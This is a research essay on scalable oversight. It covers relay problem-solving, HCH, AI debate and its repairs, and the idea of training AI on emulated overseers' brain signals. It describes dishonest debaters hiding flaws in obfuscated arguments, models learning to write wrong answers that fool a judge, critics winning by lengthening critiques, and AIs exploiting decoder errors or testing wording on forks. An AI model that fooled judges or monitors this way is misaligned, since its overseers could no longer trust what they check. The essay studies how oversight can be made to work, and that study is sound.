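In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report an autumn 2018 experiment with 103 volunteer programmers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming, and each would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. In the relay, each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the previous work. The players started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them, and solved four. In the longest chain, a one-line bug remained until the 41st player, probably because ten minutes was too short to find it in a program that size. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players, so the experiment is better evidence of how such work fails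 than of how often it does.

One player said the relay felt a lot like returning to their own project after a break. Some documents took the full ten minutes to read. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Copies of one person would have the same problem, since notes to oneself also take time to write and read.

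The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a structure closer to HCH. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added opposing quotations. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If any step looked too weak, the whole claim counted as false. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements.

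Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the cut-offs for counting a step as weak after seeing the data. With two other reasonable settings, 40% of the claims the procedure accepted were false. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Forks of one person would disagree less, which would make the results more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

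Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review, and no short quotation could correct the impression. Even a copy of a very careful reader would make this mistake if they saw only those quotations.

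### Debate

Running all 19,531 copies is wasteful if somebody can identify the branch that matters. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AIs argue over an answer in short statements while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Suppose one AI writes a large change to a program and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that calls a library. Their disagreement narrows to which version of the library is installed, and the judge can look that up. In the example tree, six choices like this lead from the top question to one of the 15,625 at the bottom, and the judge has to answer only that one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally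 that if debate can settle a problem at all, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. That would remove most of the need for copies, since a single biological expert could do the judging.

All this assumes that the honest AI knows where the lie is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports, from experiments with human debaters, that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose a number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who insists that it is prime can divide the possible factors into five ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to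 say which. When the judge picks a range, the dishonest debater divides it again, and this repeats until the judge checks a single claim, which is almost certainly true.

Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied. An honest argument can look much the same to the judge, because it is also long and depends on many steps, and the opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere. They concluded that this may limit both debate and training imitators on divided questions.

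A full tree of copies can catch the flaw if the argument is small enough. The honest physics arguments had about thirty steps, with less than half of each tree drawn, so a few hundred forks could check everything. But Barnes and Christiano note that a judge would often need 99% confidence in a single step to favour the honest side, which they consider probably unreasonable. No number of copies can search every range in the prime-number example. This problem is not limited to number theory. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI may reach the right answer by a short computation, but the same reasoning may be too long for it to write out in steps a human can judge.

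### Repairs to debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest AI doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and scores points in proportion to the error. The process repeats on that subclaim, and in the last round the human's judgement replaces the estimate.

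Suppose one of five subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each an 80% chance of being true. If the prover says that 80% is too low for a subclaim, it gains 0.2 points if the subclaim is true, which happens four times out of five, and loses 0.8 points if it is false, so on average it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

Some correct arguments also lose under this protocol. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion should be wrong with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so the claim that most studies favour the drug has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. An argument whose five subclaims must all be true has ρ = 5, the worst possible value for five subclaims.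 The main theorem guarantees an honest prover an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a tree with d levels. With six levels, that is 1/128 if ρ = 2 and only 1/78,125 if ρ = 5, and the estimator needs more computation to keep a dishonest prover below a smaller score. The example tree, in which one wrong answer makes the conclusion wrong, is therefore about the worst case for this protocol.

Three members of the team found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the theorem. Theorists are still improving the rules, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol.

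Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the human's final judgement is correct. The UK AI Security Institute's post proposes a way to relax this assumption. Suppose we know that a person is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but not on which ones. The AI that attacks a claim may then overrule the person's answers on up to that fraction of questions, and the claim survives only if it still holds with those answers changed. To stop the attacker from changing its choices to suit the argument, the operator saves a copy of it at the start and restarts that copy each time to ask which answers to overrule. The method could fail if debaters steer toward unusual questions on which the person is wrong far more often.

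### Tests with weaker judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar science and technology, with three turns each of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a wrong view of the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI arguing for one answer didn't help. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. Debate helped, but a judge who picks the right one of two statements 58% of the time is not reliable enough to be the final safeguard. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) that rhetorical tricks such as jargon moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether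 or not it was right.

Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had weaker models judge stronger ones on programming and logic problems, where a computer could check the answers. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added no measurable benefit. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but a careful human judge, emulated or not,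 could check a critic's objections in the same way.

Training is a harder test, because the AI has thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, unchanging AI judge that voted eight times on each answer. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic trained alongside it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training against a perfect answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this.

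### Advantages of literal copies

Copies of one person understand each other better than strangers do. A fork who receives the question "Is anything here suspicious?" knows what the asker counts as suspicious and how much detail they want. The asker knows how careful the fork is and which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. Training one person to split questions well also trains every copy. With 19,531 different people, the least careful of them could ruin the answer.

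It is less clear how much trust this justifies. Under the relay post, one commenter had assumed that HCH would use uploaded clones, who would at least share the goals of the person consulting them. Another doubted that even their own self of five years earlier would have been safe to scale up so far. The copies would also share one person's blind spots, and according to the forum version of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), debate and decomposition have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Discussion among the copies may not help either. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. In more varied panels, the pattern was reversed.

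With emulation, the operator could also fork the asker at the moment of asking instead of writing out a sub-question for a fresh copy, an option that HCH, as Christiano described it, does not include. The new fork would already know everything the asker had read about the case. This would have helped both the relay players, who spent their ten minutes catching up, and the judges who saw "kids" without the rest of the review. Each fork would still have to report back in words, because nobody knows how to merge the memories of two forks. Forks would also inherit whatever had misled the asker, so some sub-questions should still go to fresh copies.

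Operators can also copy and restart AI models, so models could do nearly all the splitting and checking in the back-door example. If only a few of the questions depend on what people want, such as how much risk is acceptable, a biological human expert can answer those.

Some questions don't divide well, no matter who divides them. Hubinger points out that the scheme would fail on hard problems if solving them takes flashes of insight that a tree of humans can't reproduce. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The experts' confidence comes from many past cases rather than a chain of reasons. Even the film reviews contained paragraphs that were clearly favourable although no single sentence was.

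One reply is that a person who thinks alone for years also works through small questions one after another, but that person changes along the way. A mathematician in the third year of work on a problem notices things that they could not have explained to themselves in the first, and a copy who starts fresh with half an hour and a page of notes lacks that experience. An emulated mathematician could spend the three years on the problem. At the forum post's top speed of about five times real time, that would take seven months of real time, and adding copies would not shorten it.

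## Brain activity as a record of approval

The proposal is to record the brain states in which an emulated person values an outcome, regrets it or objects to it, and to train a designed AI on these records as well as, or instead of, the person's stated verdicts. An expert often senses that something is wrong before being able to say what. For example, a reviewer may hesitate over one line of a long security audit, read on, and approve the audit half an hour later without mentioning the line. The written verdict leaves out that hesitation, but the operator of an emulated reviewer could record it from the reviewer's brain activity.

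The closest published proposal, from Mineault and colleagues, does not depend on emulation. They suggest inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, anatomy and neural data, building the useful ones into AI systems, and leaving out whatever drives aggression, the pursuit of power or sycophancy. This is more ambitious than training on recordings of brain activity, because researchers would have to understand how the brain computes rewards, not just find a pattern of activity that reliably accompanies approval.

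### From a brain state to a training signal

The operator first chooses a signal, such as the firing of a group of neurons that respond to good and bad news. The operator then matches the recording to what the person was reading, so that an objection to one sentence does not count against the next. Next, engineers train a decoder, a model that turns recorded brain activity into a label or score, such as approval. They might take a thousand recordings from cases the person approved and a thousand from cases the person rejected, and adjust the decoder until it can tell the two sets apart.

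Finally, the engineers use the decoder's scores to fit the reward model. If v is the score from the stated verdict and d is the score from the decoder, the reward model could learn to predict

v + w·d

where w sets how much the brain signal counts. Dropping v gives the version that ignores verdicts. The reward model sees only the AI's answer, so scoring new answers takes no further recordings.

A decoder predicts whatever its training labels record, such as the person's verdicts or whether each answer was in fact correct. If the labels record correctness, a high score doesn't show that the person approved.

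### Three candidate signals

Neuroscientists know most about the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, most of these neurons respond to unexpected food or drink with a burst that starts within 100 milliseconds and lasts less than 200. The size of the burst depends on the prediction error, which is the value of the reward received minus the value expected. A fully expected reward produces no response, and one worth less than expected makes the neurons fire less. In the rat recordings reported in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, the response was largest just after the experimenters changed the reward and faded as the rats got used to the change.

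Dopamine responses track how much better or worse something is than expected, which is awkward for a training signal because an AI that always gave good answers would soon produce no response in its overseer. Forks of an emulated overseer could solve this problem, since they all start from the same snapshot with the same expectations. Suppose a fork expects an answer worth 5 points, raises its estimate to 7 after a good opening, and lowers it to 4 on finding a flaw. The prediction errors are +2 and −3, which add up to −1. A second fork reads a different answer and ends at 8, so its errors add up to +3. Because both forks started at 5, the totals correctly rank the second answer above the first. A biological overseer's totals would not be comparable in this way, because their starting point would shift with every answer they read.

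Real neurons don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Dopamine neurons fire only three to five times a second at rest, so a burst can triple their rate, but a pause can't take it below zero. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that properly measuring a worse-than-expected outcome requires timing the pause. The operator also has to know which cells to read. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* describes dopamine neurons in rats that, unlike the usual ones, fire more when an expected reward fails to arrive.

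Another candidate is activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Sambuco and Versace (2026), in *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, scanned 23 people who looked at food photographs in red or yellow frames. One frame colour meant they could have orange juice on that trial if they wanted it. The nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, responded more to pictures that signalled juice than to erotic or gruesome ones. The main response when the juice arrived was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead.

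An AI's plan is more like the coloured frame than the juice to an overseer, because its results lie in the future. Brain activity recorded while the overseer reads the plan reflects what they expect from it. If the AI has misled them about the consequences, the recording will be as favourable as their verdict.

The signal closest to an objection is the error-related potential, an electrical response that scalp electrodes can detect when somebody notices a mistake. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes it as appealing because the brain produces it automatically, so researchers can collect feedback without interrupting the task. The signal indicates that something looked wrong at a particular moment, but not what was wrong or how much it mattered.

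### Near-infrared recordings of people watching machines

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) at Tufts University tested whether a headband could detect how well a machine was doing from the brain activity of the person watching it. The headband shines near-infrared light into the front of the head and measures changes in blood flow. They recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 and excluded two from the analysis. The participants watched or controlled a robot arm that moved a block, a spacecraft that had to land between flags, and a bird that had to fly between pipes. When participants only watched, a program played well at first and then, at a random moment, switched to poor moves for the rest of the attempt.

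The team trained decoders to tell good performance from bad and scored them with F1, which is high only if a decoder catches most of the bad moments and raises few false alarms. The average score was 67% for two classes, where guessing would give 50%, and 46% for three classes (good, poor and worst), where guessing would give 33%. The team had already trained these decoders on other data from the same people. The windows of data also overlapped, so the scores may be too high if near-identical windows ended up in both the training and test sets.

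The decoders mostly failed on new people. Their two-class scores ranged from 44% to 54%, depending on the task, and their three-class scores never exceeded chance. Adding some data from the new person raised the two-class scores to between 52% and 57%. Decoders trained and tested on a single person reached 79% for two classes and 75% for three, but none worked on anybody else.

In July 2026 the group used such recordings to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, took data from 21 people who had watched or controlled the robot in the earlier study, and fed the robot's old moves into its training along with the decoded brain signal. The signal could change any of three quantities: the reward for a move, the robot's estimate of how much reward the move would eventually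 lead to (its action value), or how often the robot went back over that experience. Apart from a scaling factor, the method replaced a quantity x with

x + c·μ

where c is the decoder's confidence in its label and μ is the typical size of the quantity for moves with that label.

Adjusting the action values helped most, adjusting how often the robot revisited an experience helped a little, and adjusting the reward made almost no difference. Santaniello and colleagues think action values worked best because they influence the robot's choices most directly. When the researchers scrambled some of the decoder's output, the gains shrank, which suggests the decoded signal had caused them. The signal helped only early in training.

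The weakest result is the closest to the proposal for emulated overseers, because a reward model also supplies rewards. It is only slight evidence against the proposal, because a chat model learns by a different procedure and other robot experiments have improved learning by changing the reward.

The labels are a more serious limitation, as Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge. They were based on how well the robot performed, which may have differed from the participants' own judgement. If a participant didn't mind a clumsy grasp, or had stopped paying attention, their brain activity would still have been labelled as a response to bad performance. Some participants described watching the spacecraft and the bird as boring. The headband measures blood flow near the surface of the brain, and nobody asked the participants what they found rewarding. An earlier short report, *Mapping Neural Signals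 to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), nonetheless presents the method as drawing on the "intrinsic human reward system".

The experimenters needed to know which moves were good to train the decoder, so the robot received a noisy version of information they already had. An emulated overseer would be most useful for judging an AI's answers to new and difficult questions, but nobody would have such labels for those answers. The follow-up also did not compare the brain signal with other kinds of human feedback, such as a button press.

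### Electrical recordings

Error-related potentials have given robots larger gains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis at Korea University, a simulated arm had to carry a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability p that a person had just noticed an error, and the arm received an extra reward of 1 − p. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for an arm with a detailed hand-written reward and none for an arm rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions.

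However, the brain recordings came from 12 people in an earlier study who had watched a different robot, so they can't reflect anyone's opinion of the simulated arm's movements. The experiment tests whether a robot can learn from a signal as unreliable as a decoder's output, but it leaves open whether a robot could learn from a human observer's brain activity something that its programmers did not know.

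*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used people's brain responses to build a reward model, then used that model to train a driving AI. The team recorded the brain activity of 20 people driving in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. About 300 to 500 milliseconds after the car braked, the drivers' brains produced a wave that tends to be larger when an event is surprising or demands more effort. The team trained a small network to predict from images of the road whether a scene would cause a strong wave, and it was right 82% of the time. They then trained the driving AI with a penalty for getting into such scenes, which required no further brain recordings.

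For comparison, three people spent about ten hours choosing between pairs of two-second clips of driving, and the team trained a reward model on their 2,000 choices. In the braking task, the AI trained on brain responses scored 79 out of 100 and the one trained on choices scored 66. In a left-turn task, the scores were 57 and 49. Each method had only five training runs, and the scores varied so much between runs that the differences could be luck.

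Penalising surprise works in traffic, because what startles a driver is usually dangerous. It would work badly for an overseer reading research, because an unexpectedly elegant proof is also surprising, and a correct argument may take a lot of effort to follow. An AI trained to avoid this brain response would learn to write familiar, easy answers.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) trained its decoder on better labels, the participants' own judgements. Ten people looked at AI-generated pictures and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied with each one. The decoder predicted their answers correctly 81% of the time, and it worked best on brain activity from one to two seconds before the button press. The team then used the decoder to decide when an image generator should try again. With GPT-4o's image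 model, the share of satisfactory pictures rose from 65% to 92%. But the comparison was with the first picture, so some of the improvement may have come from having more attempts.

Even here the decoder adds nothing to the button press. If it errs equally often in both directions, a label that is right 81% of the time carries about 0.3 bits about a yes-or-no judgement. The press carries one bit, which even a perfect decoder could only match. Zhang and colleagues also asked for every rating twice and discarded the cases in which the answers differed. This made the data cleaner but removed the cases in which people were unsure, where brain activity would be most likely to contain information that the button press leaves out.

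### What an emulation would repair

Most of the measurement problems disappear with an emulation. Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons through the skull, and near-infrared light doesn't reach the dopamine neurons, but an operator could read every simulated neuron separately. The near-infrared signal also lags behind the brain's response by five to seven seconds, in which someone reading at an ordinary speed covers 20 to 30 words. With a log of an emulation's activity, the operator could find which word the person was reading when the response began.

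With emulations, data would be plentiful and better controlled. The Tufts participants spent only two to five minutes on each task. An operator could give a thousand forks the same report, with one error planted in half of the copies, and compare the forks' brain activity at the sentence where the copies differ. Since all the forks start from the same state, averaging over them would isolate the response to that error. The decoder would also be applied to the same brain it was trained on, so its failure on new people would matter only if the operator emulated a second person.

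This assumes that the emulation reproduces the signal faithfully. Dopamine spreads chemically between cells and influences how synapses change, so an emulation that captures only wiring and electrical activity might reason plausibly but have the wrong dopamine responses. An emulation with frozen synapses would probably not get used to good answers in the normal way. Researchers could check the signals against recordings from the original person's brain, but they would need to make those recordings before the scan, which would probably destroy the brain.

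Better recordings can't correct a decoder with the wrong target. With perfect access to every neuron, the Tufts decoder would predict the robot's performance more accurately and the driving decoder would detect surprise better, but neither would be better at identifying what the person approves of.

### Wanting and liking

Dopamine is a risky target even if the operator can measure it perfectly, because it seems to follow what a person is driven to pursue more closely than what they enjoy. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, call these wanting and liking. In one of their main experiments, rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still showed the normal facial signs of pleasure when experimenters put a sweet liquid in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system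 made rats pursue food more, but they didn't seem to enjoy it more.

There is similar evidence from people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes. In another study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons delivered a placebo and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

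An AI trained to increase an overseer's dopamine response might therefore write answers that the overseer can't stop reading but later regrets reading. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) offers the preliminary conjecture that an AI learning human values should give more weight to liking than to wanting, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. Liking is also a flawed standard for an overseer, who may have to approve a correct but unwelcome report and reject a flattering one.

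The distinction itself is also in dispute. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation "apparent" and argues that the brain specifies a goal once, which then produces both the effort to reach it and the feeling on reaching or missing it. Sambuco and Versace found different regions active before and after the juice arrived, which fits the distinction, but their experiment can't settle the dispute because they did not ask people how much they enjoyed the juice. If Rolls is right, the choice of brain region matters less, though the cocaine study would still be a reason not to treat everything that drives behaviour as approval.

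### First reactions and considered judgement

Dopamine neurons respond within a tenth of a second, and the drivers' brain response took less than half a second. But an overseer may need half an hour to find out whether an audit is sound, and may change their mind several times, so the operator has to decide which moment to record.

Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral judgements usually begin as quick intuitions and that people come up with reasons afterwards. In one of Haidt's studies, people read about a brother and sister who had sex once, in secret and with contraception. Most said at once that it was wrong, then gave reasons the story had excluded, such as the risk of birth defects. If Haidt is right, recording early reactions captures the source of many moral judgements. Those recordings would help an operator understand the overseer, but that is a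 poor reason to train an AI on reactions the overseer might not be able to defend.

Haidt also describes people switching between views. Abortion may feel wrong while someone thinks about the fetus and right when their attention moves to the woman, and they stop reasoning when one side starts to feel right. A decoder's output for the same person could change from approval to disapproval within a minute, and averaging the two would give a number that matches neither view. Sotala adds that the conclusion may depend on the order in which a person considers several dilemmas, so even the view they settle on is not always a stable target.

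Late objections can also leave only a weak trace in brain activity. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, an unpleasant puff of air suppressed dopamine neurons less when a smell had predicted it. Similarly, an overseer who has suspected a flaw for ten minutes may show little reaction on confirming it, even though the objection is best founded then.

An operator could avoid some of these problems by taking the labels from considered judgements. One fork would read a plan for half an hour while the operator recorded its brain activity. A second fork would study the same plan for a week and give a verdict. Engineers would then train the decoder to predict the second fork's verdict from the first fork's activity. If the decoder succeeded where the first fork's own half-hour verdict was wrong, the recording would contain information missing from that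 verdict, such as an early doubt that turned out to be justified.

At the forum post's prices for running an emulation, a thousand such labels, each requiring forty hours of work, would cost $0.8 to $3.2 billion. Biological experts could do a first reading with electrodes on their heads and then the same forty hours of work for $16 to $20 million. Their recordings would be much noisier, and they would remember the first reading when they gave their verdict at the end of the week, but these drawbacks may be acceptable at about a hundredth of the price.

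### Training an AI against a decoder

Every decoder makes mistakes, and training can exploit them. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the decoder report strong approval when the overseer is only amused, and that this error outweighs any real difference in quality. If engineers pick the highest-scoring answer out of ten, they will pick such an answer about 1% of the time. The figure rises to 63% if they pick from a thousand answers, and to more than 99.9% if they pick from ten thousand. Training an AI on the score has a similar effect.

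The closest experiment is *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), which used the same 12 people's recordings as the thesis. The robot received its ordinary reward plus α(0.5 − p), where p is again the decoded probability that a person saw an error and α is the weight of the brain signal. The robot succeeded in 22% of attempts without the signal, 37% at α = 0.3 and 14% at α = 0.5. It had the fewest collisions at the highest weight, and Kim and colleagues think it had become too cautious to finish the task.

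This result shows that putting too much weight on a noisy signal can do harm, but it doesn't clearly show overoptimisation. Success rates varied widely between runs, and in the thesis, the best results came at the highest weight tested, 0.7. This difference may be because the thesis used a different formula, in which the brain signal could never become a penalty. A clear test would be to train an AI hard against a decoder of a person's brain activity and then ask that person whether they still approved of the results.

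A clear test would train an AI hard against a brain decoder and then ask the person whether they still approved of the results.

Engineers working with an emulation could defend the decoder by refitting it on verdicts from fresh forks as training goes on, just as they would refit the reward model. They could also train the AI against one decoder and check it with another that reads different neurons. These checks catch answers that fool the decoder, but they are weaker against flattery that gives the overseer real pleasure, because both decoders would then be reading the brain state correctly.

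Recordings would also make it easier to misuse a snapshot by trying arguments on fresh forks, because an AI that could read the simulated neurons would see which wording came closest to persuading a fork. The operator would therefore have to keep the recordings from the AI in training and limit how often its answers reach the forks.

### Asking the overseer instead

Brain activity seems to give more information than a choice between two answers, but an overseer can also give more by writing a comment. For example, they can write that they are 70% confident in a plan and that the handling of passwords on line 40 bothers them. An engineer can then check that specific problem. A decoder might detect the same doubt in the overseer's brain activity, but someone would still have to find out what it was about. A biological expert can write the same comment without any recording.

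Recordings could add more when people don't know, or can't express, what influenced them. The cocaine users were wrong about their own choices. Sotala mentions a test in which children receive the treats on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, so their choices misrepresent what they want. An adult overseer who approves a plan out of habit or politeness may be doing something similar.

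Recordings could also reveal lapses of attention. Zhuang and colleagues discarded trials in which eye tracking showed that the driver was not looking at the car ahead. An operator could discard a fork's verdict if the fork's brain activity suggested that they had skimmed a crucial paragraph. A cheap eye tracker allows a rougher version of this check on biological overseers.

The safest way to use a decoder may be to let it prompt questions to the fork instead of setting the AI's reward. If a fork's brain shows an error response to a sentence that its written verdict doesn't mention, the operator could ask the fork to look at that sentence again. The AI would then train only on what the fork said after looking. A false alarm would take a minute of the fork's time, and the AI would gain much less from fooling the decoder because a high decoder score would no longer directly earn it reward.

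Researchers could try this now with biological readers by planting errors in technical reports, recording experts' brain activity and eye movements as they read, and counting how many errors produced a response but no comment. If experts nearly always mention the errors their brains react to, even a perfect recording would add little to a careful written review.

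## What full access to a brain reveals about its owner's values

A decoder for approval gives, at best, one person's reaction to one answer. An AI that has to act in situations the overseer never judged needs information about what the overseer cares about, and how much. The operator of an emulation has its complete wiring and a log of every simulated neuron, and can rerun it under any conditions. Even so, good analysis of this data may not be enough to find the person's values.

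### A fully known chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a system with no missing data. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 that engineers understand down to the last transistor. An earlier team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Using a simulator built from that map, Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as if they had come from a brain.

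They first disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any of another 186 stopped only one. Those 186 belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

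Jonas and Kording next looked for transistors whose activity tracked something on the screen. A few switched on much more often when the most recent pixel had a certain brightness, just as some neurons respond to certain sights. The five they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. An operator who finds a neuron that fires whenever the overseer reads a humane plan could make the mistake of inferring the neuron's role from that correlation.

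Other methods did better. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some components matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. A statistical test of which parts influence which found some real connections and missed others. But no method uncovered the basic cycle that engineering students learn early on, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next.

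Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a processor to a brain. They also think the damage experiments would have been more meaningful if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. The operator of an emulation has something like that control, because they choose what the person reads. Knowing what to look for would also have helped. A researcher who knows that processors contain adders can search for one, but nobody knows what the corresponding part would be for a value. Finding a goal would also have been harder than what the study attempted. The aim of Donkey Kong is in the game's code, and anyone can change it by loading another game, without altering the chip.

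### Same verdicts, different values

Suppose the analysis succeeded so well that an AI could predict everything the overseer would ever do. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the AI still could not work out what the overseer wants from those predictions alone. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour π if

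p(R) = π

For example, a reviewer might approve plans that engineers have tested and reject untested ones unless the author writes confidently. The table shows how much the reviewer values approving a plan, where rejecting it is always worth 0.

| What the reviewer wants | Tested, plain prose | Untested, plain prose | Untested, confident prose | How the reviewer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plans | +1 | −1 | −1 | Picks the better option, but overrates confident plans by 2 |
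| Safe plans and confident prose | +1 | −1 | +1 | Picks the better option, without mistakes |
| Unsafe plans | −1 | +1 | +1 | Reverses every value, then chooses as in the first row |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |

All four reviewers approve the first plan, reject the second and approve the third, but an AI acting on their behalf should decide differently for each reviewer. It should reject the confident, untested plan for the first reviewer and approve it for the second. For the third, it should approve both untested plans and reject the tested one. For the fourth, it doesn't matter what the AI does. Observing more behaviour of the same kind would not help the AI tell the reviewers apart, because any reward function can explain any behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and does whatever the person does. If an AI can't rule out any reward function,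 then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The third row differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the values and one on the method of choosing. The two programs are therefore almost equally long, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

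No explanation can be much simpler than those in the second and fourth rows. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The fourth row is that program with a reward of zero. The second row is the same program with an added line that gives one point for doing whatever the program does, which makes the person never wrong. An explanation like the first also has to record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large each one is. For a real person, this would include why hearing an irrelevant number seems to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

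Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but call it a conjecture. Every program that reproduces a whole person is complicated, so the complexity of human biases doesn't show that a shorter program could leave them out. If brains keep goals separate from ways of pursuing them, the shortest program might too. Even then, a program with the opposite goals would differ by only a couple of symbols.

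### What internal data adds

The theorem is about behaviour, but an emulation's operator sees much more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how this could help. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in, which fits two opposite motives. She may want to win money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because of his confidence.

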